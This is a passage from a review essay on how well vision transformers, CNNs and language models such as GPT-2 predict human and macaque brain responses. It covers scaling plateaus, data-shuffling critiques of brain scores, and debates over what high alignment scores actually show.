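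The architectures did differ in their deeper layers. The deepest layers of the CNNs predicted the EEG poorly, particularly after 200 milliseconds, when the response reflects more complex processing. The deep layers of the ViTs predicted it better. Even in CORnet-S, a CNN whose designers named its stages after V1, V2, V4 and IT, the "IT" stage predicted it poorly. Scoring only each network's best layer, as the 2024 fMRI study did, would have hidden this difference between the architectures.

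One of the two explanations Baghel and colleagues offer is that a CNN trained to sort images into 1,000 categories discards whatever doesn't help with sorting. Their own controls count against this, because a ResNet-50 trained without labels and the CNN version of CLIP, which learned from captions, also became worse predictors in their deepest layers.

The other explanation is that self-attention keeps information from every patch available throughout the network. This is more plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one matched pair, the two versions of CLIP. The layers were also not quite comparable. AlexNet's last layer contains only 1,000 category scores and the last layer of CLIP's CNN pools the image into a single vector, while the final block of a ViT still has a token for every patch. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much spatial detail remained in the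 layers the researchers compared. That can't explain all of it, since CLIP's ViT had a stronger late response than its CNN even with only the CLS token.

### Language models and visual responses

Language models can also predict brain responses to images. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that these representations align with those of large language models. Some researchers have taken such results, along with the success of CLIP, as a sign that the human visual cortex is "language-aligned", meaning that language has helped to shape it.

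*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al.) reports that language models also predict visual responses in macaques. Language cannot have shaped a macaque's visual cortex, so the ability of these models to predict human visual responses is not evidence that language shaped the human visual cortex.

The overlap may be narrower than these results imply. In Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's RSA comparison, language models trained to predict the next word matched the lateral occipitotemporal cortex better than vision models did. In early visual and ventral regions, the language models' similarity to the brain was close to zero or negative. The researchers note that studies with broader matches used models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Using RSA rather than a fitted regression probably also contributed to the difference.

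The same study gives a reason to doubt that the language models' processing mattered much. Some of the match was already present in the first layer, and its strength there correlated at 0.97 with its eventual level. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the match comes from something close to a "bag-of-concepts", a list of the things mentioned. If so, a transformer can match the visual cortex here largely because of the words it receives, and self-attention improves the match only modestly.

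### Do better networks make better models of the brain?

For several years after 2014, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT more accurately. If this trend had continued, neuroscientists could have relied on engineers for ever better models of vision. All sides in the current dispute agree that it has ended, but they disagree about whether predictivity has levelled off or started to fall.

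Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks' ability to predict neural responses was falling. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the argument to three datasets. For Brain-Score's recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), predictivity rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the neural variance. Predictivity declined among more accurate networks.

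The second set came from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes while electrodes recorded from posterior IT. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on ImageNet and four exceeded it. Predictivity again rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a ViT from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small CNN from 2019.

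The third set concerned which parts of an image a network relies on. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the regions they considered most useful for recognising an object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A CNN trained to resist deliberately misleading images matched best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well and often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. Linsley and colleagues think this explains the decline in IT, because networks now succeed by strategies that primates don't use.

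Transformers became dominant over the same period, but Linsley and colleagues found no design choice that explained the differences among the more accurate networks. Whether a network was a ViT or a CNN made no detectable difference, and neither did its size or the variety of its training data.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead. Rather than collect existing networks, they trained more than 600 under controlled conditions, including CNNs and ViTs of many sizes, on anything from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a dataset of everyday objects. They scored each network on Brain-Score's recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. Then they fitted a curve to each kind of score:

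Neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the first number is the limit. The curves imply these scores:

| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
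| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The paper therefore provides no evidence that brain predictivity keeps rising with scale. Only the behavioural score keeps rising, and its limit of 1 is an extrapolation with little practical meaning, because reaching 0.9 on the fitted curve would take around 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that extra data helped more than extra parameters. They estimated that the best way to use ten times the computation would be to have about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters.

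The two groups' behavioural results appear contradictory because the groups measured different things. A network can confuse the same objects that a primate does while relying on different parts of the image. Linsley and colleagues themselves note that as networks have become more accurate, their errors have become more like people's.

The neural results are harder to reconcile. The groups plotted their results differently. Linsley and colleagues fitted their trend lines only to the networks that predicted IT best at each level of accuracy, so the decline describes those networks and not the typical one. Their networks also differed in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf controlled such differences better, but they trained on modest datasets, so they could have missed a decline that begins with internet-scale training.

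Gokce and Schrimpf, now with Yingtian Tang, partly closed that gap in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They scored the earlier networks on eight datasets from monkeys and people, covering electrode recordings, fMRI, EEG and MEG. Predictivity levelled off in all of them. Large public models that weren't used to fit the curves, including DINOv3 and CLIP, followed the same trend. Among networks trained on ImageNet or EcoSet, average scores rose with accuracy, and the gains shrank near the top but never reversed. However, that average covers many brain areas and datasets, so it could hide a decline in IT alone. There is now broad evidence for a plateau but narrower evidence for a fall, which depends on the most accurate networks and on recordings from macaque IT.

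Each group has tried to overcome the limit. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify images while relying on the regions that people had marked in ClickMe, which improved the networks' predictions of IT. They now want to replace internet images with something closer to an animal's experience. A talk abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session describes a first step, a rendering engine that generates different visual "diets" for networks of a standard design.

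*Multimodal Scaling Laws* reports small gains from training networks on brain recordings and ImageNet together. A large ViT's average score rose from 0.539 to 0.547 and a small one's from 0.529 to 0.535, while the small one's ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the paper concludes that the limit comes from ordinary training and not from the architecture alone. Fitting the regression to more brain data had a larger effect than any change to the networks, so some of the apparent plateau reflects a shortage of recordings.

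### What is specific to transformers

A well-trained ViT predicts the adult visual cortex about as well as other well-trained networks do. Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions along which a network's features vary) in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI data were those the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain, as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that higher-dimensional features predict better is compatible with this, since a regression can use minor dimensions that hardly affect RSA.

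On this account, CNNs also have most of what a ViT shares with the visual cortex. The match would then come from the structure of natural images and from training demanding enough for a network to learn that structure. It is still interesting, because it suggests that brains have found the same structure. But it supports the claim that successful image networks in general share representations with the brain, and doesn't single out transformers.

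Pretrained ViTs also show orientation selectivity, the feature most closely associated with V1. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed the models striped patterns at 36 orientations and found many units that preferred one orientation, with tuning about as sharp as that of V1 neurons. A ViT has no built-in local filters beyond its patches, so the models had to learn this selectivity. How far into the network it persisted depended mostly on the training objective. In DINOv2 and DINOv3 it remained strong past the halfway point, while in a model trained to predict images piece by piece it collapsed after the first tenth of the layers. Mohan and colleagues used no brain recordings and instead compared the models with known properties of V1.

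ViTs depend unusually heavily on data. In both scaling studies, CNNs trained on few images predicted the brain far better than ViTs did, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that some CNNs scored well even before training. With enough images the ViTs caught up, and some overtook CORnet-S. ViTs also gained the most from additional training on brain recordings, whereas ResNet-50 and another CNN barely improved or got worse. We would expect both results from a design with a weak inductive bias, which takes more of its structure from its training data. Most comparisons with the adult cortex use networks trained on millions or billions of images, by which point most of the differences between architectures have disappeared.

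## Language models as predictors of the brain's response to language

Studies of language have produced bolder claims than studies of vision. In 2021 and 2022, three research groups reported that transformers trained on text could predict how people's brains respond to words and sentences. Two of the groups also argued that brains and language models perform the same task, predicting the next word.

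Most of this work uses GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its surprise at the word that does come next is

surprise = −ln p

where p is the probability it had assigned to that word. In one of the studies, GPT-2 processed a story in which a photographer throws down cookies to entice some monkeys. It gave the word "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, so its surprise was 0.20. A word with a probability of 0.01 would have had a surprise of 4.61. Training lowers the average surprise. Researchers usually report the exponential of that average, called perplexity. An average surprise of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were guessing among 20 equally likely words.

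According to predictive coding theory, the brain also constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Brains and language models might then represent language similarly because both are optimised for prediction. Under this hypothesis, they share an objective and the computations that serve it, but not necessarily a learning rule.

### Three studies that made the case

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) extended the Brain-Score approach from vision to language. It scored 43 models, from simple word vectors to large transformers, on three existing datasets of recordings from the language network. This network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, had the best overall results.

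| Recordings | People | Material | Ceiling (r) | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 52 sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

The famous figure of "close to 100%", which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still repeats, sounds more complete than it is. The percentage is relative to a ceiling, which for the passages is a correlation of about 0.32, or roughly a tenth of the variance in the recorded responses. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated this ceiling by comparing people with one another, and they acknowledge that it is low compared with 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT.

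Schrimpf and colleagues based their argument about prediction on a comparison across models. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that were better at predicting words also better predicted how long people spent reading each word. They concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" language comprehension in the brain.

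The 43 models differed in size, design and training text, and any of these differences could have produced the correlation. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) reduced this problem by training 36 transformers on the same Wikipedia text, some to predict the next word and others to fill in a hidden one. They tested the networks at many points in training against fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading isolated Dutch sentences.

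The brain scores were tiny, with correlations of 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for MEG in a representative network, because the recordings were noisy and each came from a single showing. They were higher for networks that predicted more words correctly. This accuracy correlated with brain scores at 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG, and it explained more of the differences between scores than any other property the researchers examined, including the amount of training. But among networks trained to predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked at an accuracy of 32%, and networks that reached 46% scored significantly lower.

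In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that the brain predicts words as people listen. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people went through the transcript, guessing each of its 5,113 words. On average, 28% of them guessed a given word correctly. Words that were easier for people to guess were also easier for GPT-2 to predict (r = 0.79).

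The researchers then tried to predict the patients' brain activity from GloVe, which gives each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't change with context. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, a word's vector predicted activity after the patient heard the word and, on average, up to 800 milliseconds before it began. Because neighbouring words are related, the researchers checked whether this early effect was left-over activity from the previous word. The effect survived when they removed information about the previous word, and when they replaced GloVe with random vectors that carried no meaning. When GPT-2 guessed wrongly, activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the patient heard.

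Goldstein and colleagues proposed that brains and models like GPT-2 share three principles: they predict the next word before it arrives, register surprise when the prediction is wrong, and represent each word in a way that depends on its context. The researchers did not claim that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

### Shuffled sentences and simple predictors

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles reanalysed all three of Schrimpf and colleagues' datasets, first in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and then more fully in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

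Their main objection was that the original study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Since responses to neighbouring sentences are alike, partly for reasons unrelated to language, a regression can do well on the test sentences just by identifying which passage they came from.

To measure this effect, the group built a predictor that contained no language. It gave each sentence a list of numbers similar to those for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those for other passages. With shuffled data, this predictor matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the electrode recordings and nearly all in the stories. Some of that variance may still be linguistic, since sentences in the same passage share a topic,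 but the shuffled test cannot separate the linguistic part from the rest.

When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, GPT2-XL scored lower but still above zero, and several of the original conclusions no longer held. Among models that use context, perplexity no longer correlated significantly with brain scores on any dataset when the researchers used the best features from each model. Transformers that process text from left to right no longer consistently beat those that use context from both sides, or recent recurrent networks. For the passages, early and late layers had scored best with shuffled data, but middle layers scored best without shuffling.

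The original study also favoured left-to-right models in how it represented sentences. fMRI gave one response per sentence, whereas a transformer has a vector for every token, and the study used only the vector for the last token, which was always the full stop. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector can include information from the whole sentence, but in a bidirectional model every token's vector can. When only the last token was used, left-to-right transformers significantly outscored bidirectional ones in 51% of comparisons on the passages. Averaging or summing over all the tokens reduced this to below 10%.

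The group also asked how much of the remaining match simple features could explain. They fitted one regression with the simple features alone and another that added GPT2-XL, then calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5%, and the two together explain 4.2%. GPT2-XL then adds only 0.7 points, so the simple features account for 82.5% of what it explained. In the passages, which came from two experiments, Feghhi and colleagues obtained these shares, with each row adding to the one above:

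| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense in which each word is used | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The features in the first two rows require almost no understanding of context. The last row is less damaging, because identifying a sentence's structure is part of understanding it, and the researchers derived their structure features from a language model. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained.

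These results undermine the near-100% figure as evidence of shared language processing, but they do not discredit the field. Hadidi and colleagues found only one case of shuffling among 28 studies that used other datasets, and they list Caucheteux and King's study among those without it. A few hundred sentences are also too few to properly fit a model with 1,600 features per layer, so such small datasets favour simple predictors.

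Removing everything that correlates with position could also remove some of the signal from the language processing that the researchers wanted to study. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word as readers assemble the meaning of the sentence.

### Prediction or useful features?

The correlation between word prediction and brain scores does hold in some larger datasets. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found it in fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They compared 97 sets of features taken from language models, translation systems, word vectors and other language software. Sets that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the fMRI recordings better, with a correlation of 0.847 between the two scores.

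They objected to the explanation. A model that predicts words well has to learn about grammar, topics and what pronouns refer to, and these features are useful for almost any language task. Antonello and Huth measured this general usefulness by testing how well each set of features predicted the other 96. This usefulness correlated with brain scores at 0.864, about as strongly as word-prediction performance did.

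As a deliberately absurd comparison, they then scored each set on how well it predicted the features of a system that translates English into German. These scores also correlated strongly with brain scores, at 0.780. The reasoning that supports the prediction hypothesis would therefore imply that the brain understands English by translating it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

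Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2. Later layers contain more information about the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers do not. In the 12-layer version, however, the ninth layer predicted brain activity best, and the twelfth explained no additional activity anywhere in the cortex.

This second argument is weaker than the German example because GPT-2's last layer has to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary, while a brain might predict in some other form, such as broad meanings. Antonello and Huth accept that this is plausible but want supporters of the idea to state it precisely enough to test. They claim only that these brain scores cannot show that the brain predicts.

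Goldstein and colleagues' recordings provide more direct evidence, because the activity came before the word. Antonello and Huth reply that the brain can produce information that is useful for prediction without producing it for that purpose. GPT-2's guess depends only on the preceding words, so brain activity might match the guess, right or wrong, just because the brain is remembering those words. Controlling for only the immediately preceding word does not rule this out.

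Recent experiments have mostly added to the doubts. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same text well. Their success suggests that a model can predict words well without matching the brain well. The altered models did worse on more than 200 language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need brain alignment to be competent with language. The result also fits Antonello and Huth's account, since removing the features that predict the brain would remove features useful for many other purposes.

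*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested whether word prediction is the main reason transformers match brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Transformers predicted brain activity in all three languages. But the surprise of each word did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers, as it should have if the hypothesis were right. The paper suggests that stable correspondences in word meaning may explain more of the match.

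### What training contributes

Schrimpf and colleagues also scored models with random weights. Untrained GPT2-XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average, which they took as a sign that the transformer design makes a network more brain-like. If so, part of the resemblance would not depend on learning.

Feghhi and colleagues attributed untrained transformers' ability to predict brain responses to sentence position and length. Even a random transformer adds a position vector to each token, so sentences at the same place in a passage receive similar features. Its units' average output is also slightly positive, so summing over the tokens gives larger totals for longer sentences. Hadidi and colleagues found that, in every dataset, position and word count accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. Similar cues may have contributed to the above-chance scores of Caucheteux and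 King's untrained networks, though nobody has shown this.

Trained models often receive thousands of times more text than a child hears, which is a problem for using them as models of human learning. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They estimate that a child hears or reads about 100 million words in the first ten years. The model trained on that amount predicted fMRI responses to the passages almost as well as the best of the four.

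The comparison with children is loose, because the text came from books and Wikipedia and the model went through it repeatedly, processing about 1.9 billion tokens in all. The brain scores are a bigger concern. Hosseini and colleagues used the same passages and scoring method as Schrimpf and colleagues, and Hadidi and colleagues include the Hosseini study among those that shuffled the data. Under those conditions, a predictor trained on no text can do about as well, so the result should be repeated with whole passages held out.

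AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight models through much longer training. Brain scores and word prediction improved together for about the first 2 billion tokens. The link then weakened, although the models kept improving until about 300 billion tokens. This resembles the plateau in vision and extends Caucheteux and King's finding that the models best at predicting words were not the best at predicting brain responses.

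AlKhamissi and colleagues connect the early rise to formal competence, a model's knowledge of the rules and patterns of language. Reasoning and knowledge of the world develop later and contribute less to the match. That makes sense if the language network mainly handles linguistic form and other parts of the brain handle reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that models still fall short of the ceiling on a larger and stricter set of benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-2 had nearly reached it.

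Some researchers found that model size does not reliably predict brain scores once the number of features is held constant. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports instead that scores rise with model size and with the length of the preceding text. The two findings may be compatible, because larger models usually give the regression more features.

### What remains after the controls

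The podcast recordings provide the best evidence that the match between models and brains reflects more than word meanings and position. GPT-2's vectors, which change with context, predicted activity at 71 left-hemisphere electrodes where GloVe's had failed. Goldstein and colleagues then swapped the vectors between different occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence received the vector for "monkey" in another. This made the predictions substantially worse. Since the swap didn't change which word each vector was paired with, the brain activity must have varied with something about each occurrence that GPT-2 also represents. Caucheteux and King found a similar advantage for context in fMRI, though the largest gain in correlation they report for any region was only 0.016.

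There is also some agreement in timing. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, report that deeper layers of language models correspond to later activity in the brain's language areas. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* finds such an ordering for both the most and the least predictable words, so the ordering doesn't depend on the brain guessing the word correctly. Both systems may build complex features from simpler ones, but that is a much looser similarity than performing the same operations.

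In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) addresses the concern that models match the brain only because they have so many features. The correlations between models and brain responses persisted when he reduced the number of dimensions and when he used other measures of similarity.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether single units in a model correspond to brain responses. The researchers paired each voxel with its best-matching unit in each of 12 models, rather than fitting a regression over all the units, then repeated the comparison after a random rotation had mixed the units together. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and every model did worse. The match therefore depends somewhat on the individual units. But the brain data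 came from the same passages that Hadidi and colleagues criticised, and a unit that only tracks sentence length could produce a similar drop.

These results are mainly evidence of shared representations. Brains and language models both encode what words mean and, to a smaller extent, how context changes those meanings. The case for a shared computation is weaker. The brain may well predict upcoming words, but its match with language models is not good evidence that it does. The results also don't suggest that the brain uses anything like self-attention, because the recurrent networks that Hadidi and colleagues tested predicted brain responses about as well as transformers did. The recordings cannot show whether children and models learn language in similar ways, because they came from people who were already fluent.

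## What a high prediction score does and does not show

A high prediction score means that a regression can predict some of the recorded brain activity from a model's features. A model can score well without working like the brain, either because the regression is flexible or because almost any network trained on photographs acquires the features the regression needs. Many researchers nonetheless conclude from high scores that a model works like the brain, and several recent studies examine the measures to find out how far that conclusion holds.

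### Comparing models with other brains

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other brains as the standard for how high a score has to be. Alan Turing's original test required a machine to behave indistinguishably from a person. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires a model's internal activity to resemble each brain's about as closely as the brains resemble one another.

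Researchers choose a similarity measure and use it, with a correction for noise, to compare the brains of every pair of people or animals. They then compare the model with each brain in the same way, and use a statistical test to compare the two sets of scores. The model passes if the test finds no difference and the model is not systematically further from the brains than the brains are from each other. A model of a whole organism also has to match the organism's behaviour.

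No existing model matches brain responses as closely as individuals match one another across all the brain areas tested. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on widely used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex and mouse visual cortex, but fall well short in monkey frontal cortex and in human responses to sound.

The test is easy to pass when there are few subjects, because a small sample rarely reveals a difference. With two monkeys, as in Brain-Score's original recordings, there are at most two brain-to-brain scores and two model-to-brain scores. Even if the model scored lower in every comparison, a rank test on those four numbers could not give a p-value below 1/6. Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too lenient, but they attribute this to the datasets and recommend collecting more data.

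Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to their 47 models and ten people. With linear prediction, the best model for each region did at least as well as another person's brain in 13 of 19 visual regions, and fell short by no more than about a fifth in the others. A model can predict better than a brain partly because the other person's fMRI data contain noise and the model's features do not. The standard became substantially harder to meet when the researchers predicted each person's activity from the average of the other nine, which cancels much of the noise. The scores were also low in absolute terms. One version of V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 slightly better than another person's V1 did, but it explained only 17% of the variance.

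Once several very different models reach the standard, linear prediction can't show which is most like the brain. RSA, which involves no fitting, left much more room for improvement. The table gives the scores of one large V-JEPA 2 model as a share of the agreement between two people.

| Region | Linear prediction | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| V4 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| MT, which responds to motion | 0.85 | 0.51 |
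| Fusiform region, which responds to faces | 0.77 | 0.30 |

The regression can weight the model's features differently for each brain region, so a model with rich enough features can predict activity in regions that do quite different things. Höfling and colleagues think that predicting such different regions should count against the model as an account of any one of them. Higher visual areas respond to more complex features than V1 does, so a good model of V1 should not predict those areas as well as it predicts V1.

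### Patterns across regions

They turned this intuition into a second test, called alignment pattern analysis. They compared activity in one person's V1 with activity in all 19 regions of another person's brain. The resulting list of 19 scores is V1's alignment pattern. To get a model's pattern, they took the layer that best matched V1, compared it with the same 19 regions, and correlated its list with the brain's. With invented scores for four regions, the comparison might look like this:

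| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.14 |

The two models match V1 equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But Model B matches V4 even better than it matches V1, and no person's V1 does this when compared with other people's brains.

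The real patterns were similar from person to person. The average RSA correlation between one person's pattern and that of the others ranged from 0.68 in V4 to 0.91 in V1. No model's pattern matched the real ones this closely. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the best scores overall, had some of the least brain-like patterns. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be among the best on both its score and its pattern, most candidates for most regions dropped out, including V-JEPA 2.

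It is less clear what the patterns measure. Höfling and colleagues compared them with a map of the brain's wiring, averaged over scans of 1,065 people. The two agreed more than chance in only six of the 19 regions, three of which were the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Some of what brains share and the models lack may also have nothing to do with how brains process images. For example, a clip might prompt the same eye movements in every viewer. The models' failure to reproduce the patterns is good evidence that they differ from brains, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

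Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at predicting a brain region's responses without being a good model of how the region works. Such a model is still valuable. Feather and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used a network to design images that made particular neurons respond especially strongly. This is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, because the images are new and the prediction could easily fail.

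### The same similarities from different neurons

RSA is stricter than linear prediction, but *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* shows that it can also miss differences between systems. Two systems can match in decoding, which is how well the activity of a whole population distinguishes one stimulus from another, but differ in encoding, which is how each neuron responds across the stimuli and so how the work is divided among neurons.

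Suppose that two small networks respond to four handwritten digits, and that each neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

| Digit | Network A, four neurons | Network B, three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

Each neuron in A responds to a single digit, while each neuron in B responds to two. Yet in both networks, any two digits differ in the state of exactly two neurons, so the two RDMs are identical. Linear prediction would not distinguish the networks either, because the activity of each neuron in B is the sum of the activity of two neurons in A. The difference would matter in an intervention, because silencing the first neuron would change A's response to one digit and B's response to two.

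The paper reports a real version of this example. The researchers trained 20 copies of a small CNN to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an extra loss term that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. When compared with the ordinary networks, the specialised networks had an RSA score of 0.961 and other ordinary networks had 0.958, a difference well within chance. But a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

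The networks also worked differently. In the specialised networks, units that responded most strongly to the same digit had stronger connections with one another. These networks also recognised slightly fewer of the heavily blurred digits, 28% compared with 32% for the others.

The researchers then ran a related test on a ViT. Every token in a ViT has its own copy of each feature, so it isn't obvious what counts as a neuron. They treated each combination of token and feature as a unit, which gave about 151,000 units, and kept 2,000 that responded strongly. They then drew some samples that covered the full range of responses among these units and others that came from a few tight clusters of similar units. Both kinds of sample scored high on the usual similarity measures, which did not distinguish between them.

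Both samples came from the same ViT, so the test does not measure whether a ViT is organised like the visual cortex, and the paper makes no claim about that. But the result means that a high RSA score between a ViT and the cortex would not settle whether the two are organised alike.

### Features that most networks learn

Even a perfect measure would not show what caused a match. Chen and Bonner attributed most of the match between networks and brains to features that networks trained on photographs learn whatever their design. They scored each dimension of a network on universality, meaning how well other networks' features could predict it, and on brain similarity, meaning how well human fMRI activity could predict it. The two scores correlated at 0.65 among 19 networks with different architectures, including ViTs, and at 0.68 among nine networks with the same architecture but different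 training tasks. Hardly any dimensions were similar to the brain but found in only a few networks. A feature that brains shared with transformers but not with CNNs would have been one of these rare dimensions.

Chen and Bonner kept only each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image and discarded its location. If self-attention relates distant parts of an image in a brain-like way, their method might not have detected it.

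*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* extends the finding to 162 networks and describes what they share. The researchers reduced each network to 50 dimensions, then showed people the images that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. For the most universal dimensions, people usually said the images shared a type of object or a meaning. For the least universal, people found no pattern 78% of the time. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted macaque IT (r = 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (r = 0.76).

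The paper concludes that neither architecture, objective nor training data accounts for universality, but this seems too strong for training data. Networks trained on ImageNet and on a larger version of it were equally universal, but both collections contain varied photographs of everyday things. Networks trained only on indoor scenes had low universality, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12 when grouped by type of training task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.06, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. Höfling and colleagues also found that the indoor-scene networks were consistently the worst at predicting brain activity. Convergence may therefore require varied images of the ordinary world, which people's visual experience also provides.

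### Why would different systems converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. It found that as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. If the hypothesis is right, and if brains are converging on the same model of reality, then a transformer resembles the brain because both represent the same world.

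Later work leaves less convergence to explain. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that similarity scores are inflated in two ways. The score expected by chance depends on how wide the networks are, and networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers from which to report the highest score. Correcting for both removed most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure, though each item still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models are much more alike in which items they relate than in how closely they relate them. When similarity values had to match to within 0.01, only about 5% of the measured alignment remained.

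In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, such as their senses, goals and the statistics of their input. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, detect ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. Where the constraints differ, the representations should differ systematically, and neither system need be wrong. Bosch and colleagues therefore reject the idea of a single best representation. They allow that some representations may be universal, but expect these to be few.

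On the Platonic view, larger models trained on more data should keep getting closer to the brain, while Bosch and colleagues expect progress to stall unless the model's constraints also become more like an animal's. The plateau in predictions of the visual cortex fits their account better, although a shortage of recordings may explain part of it. On either account, the learning rule has little effect on the representation, so two systems that learn by quite different procedures could reach the same one if they face the same world and similar demands.

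### Networks that have learned nothing

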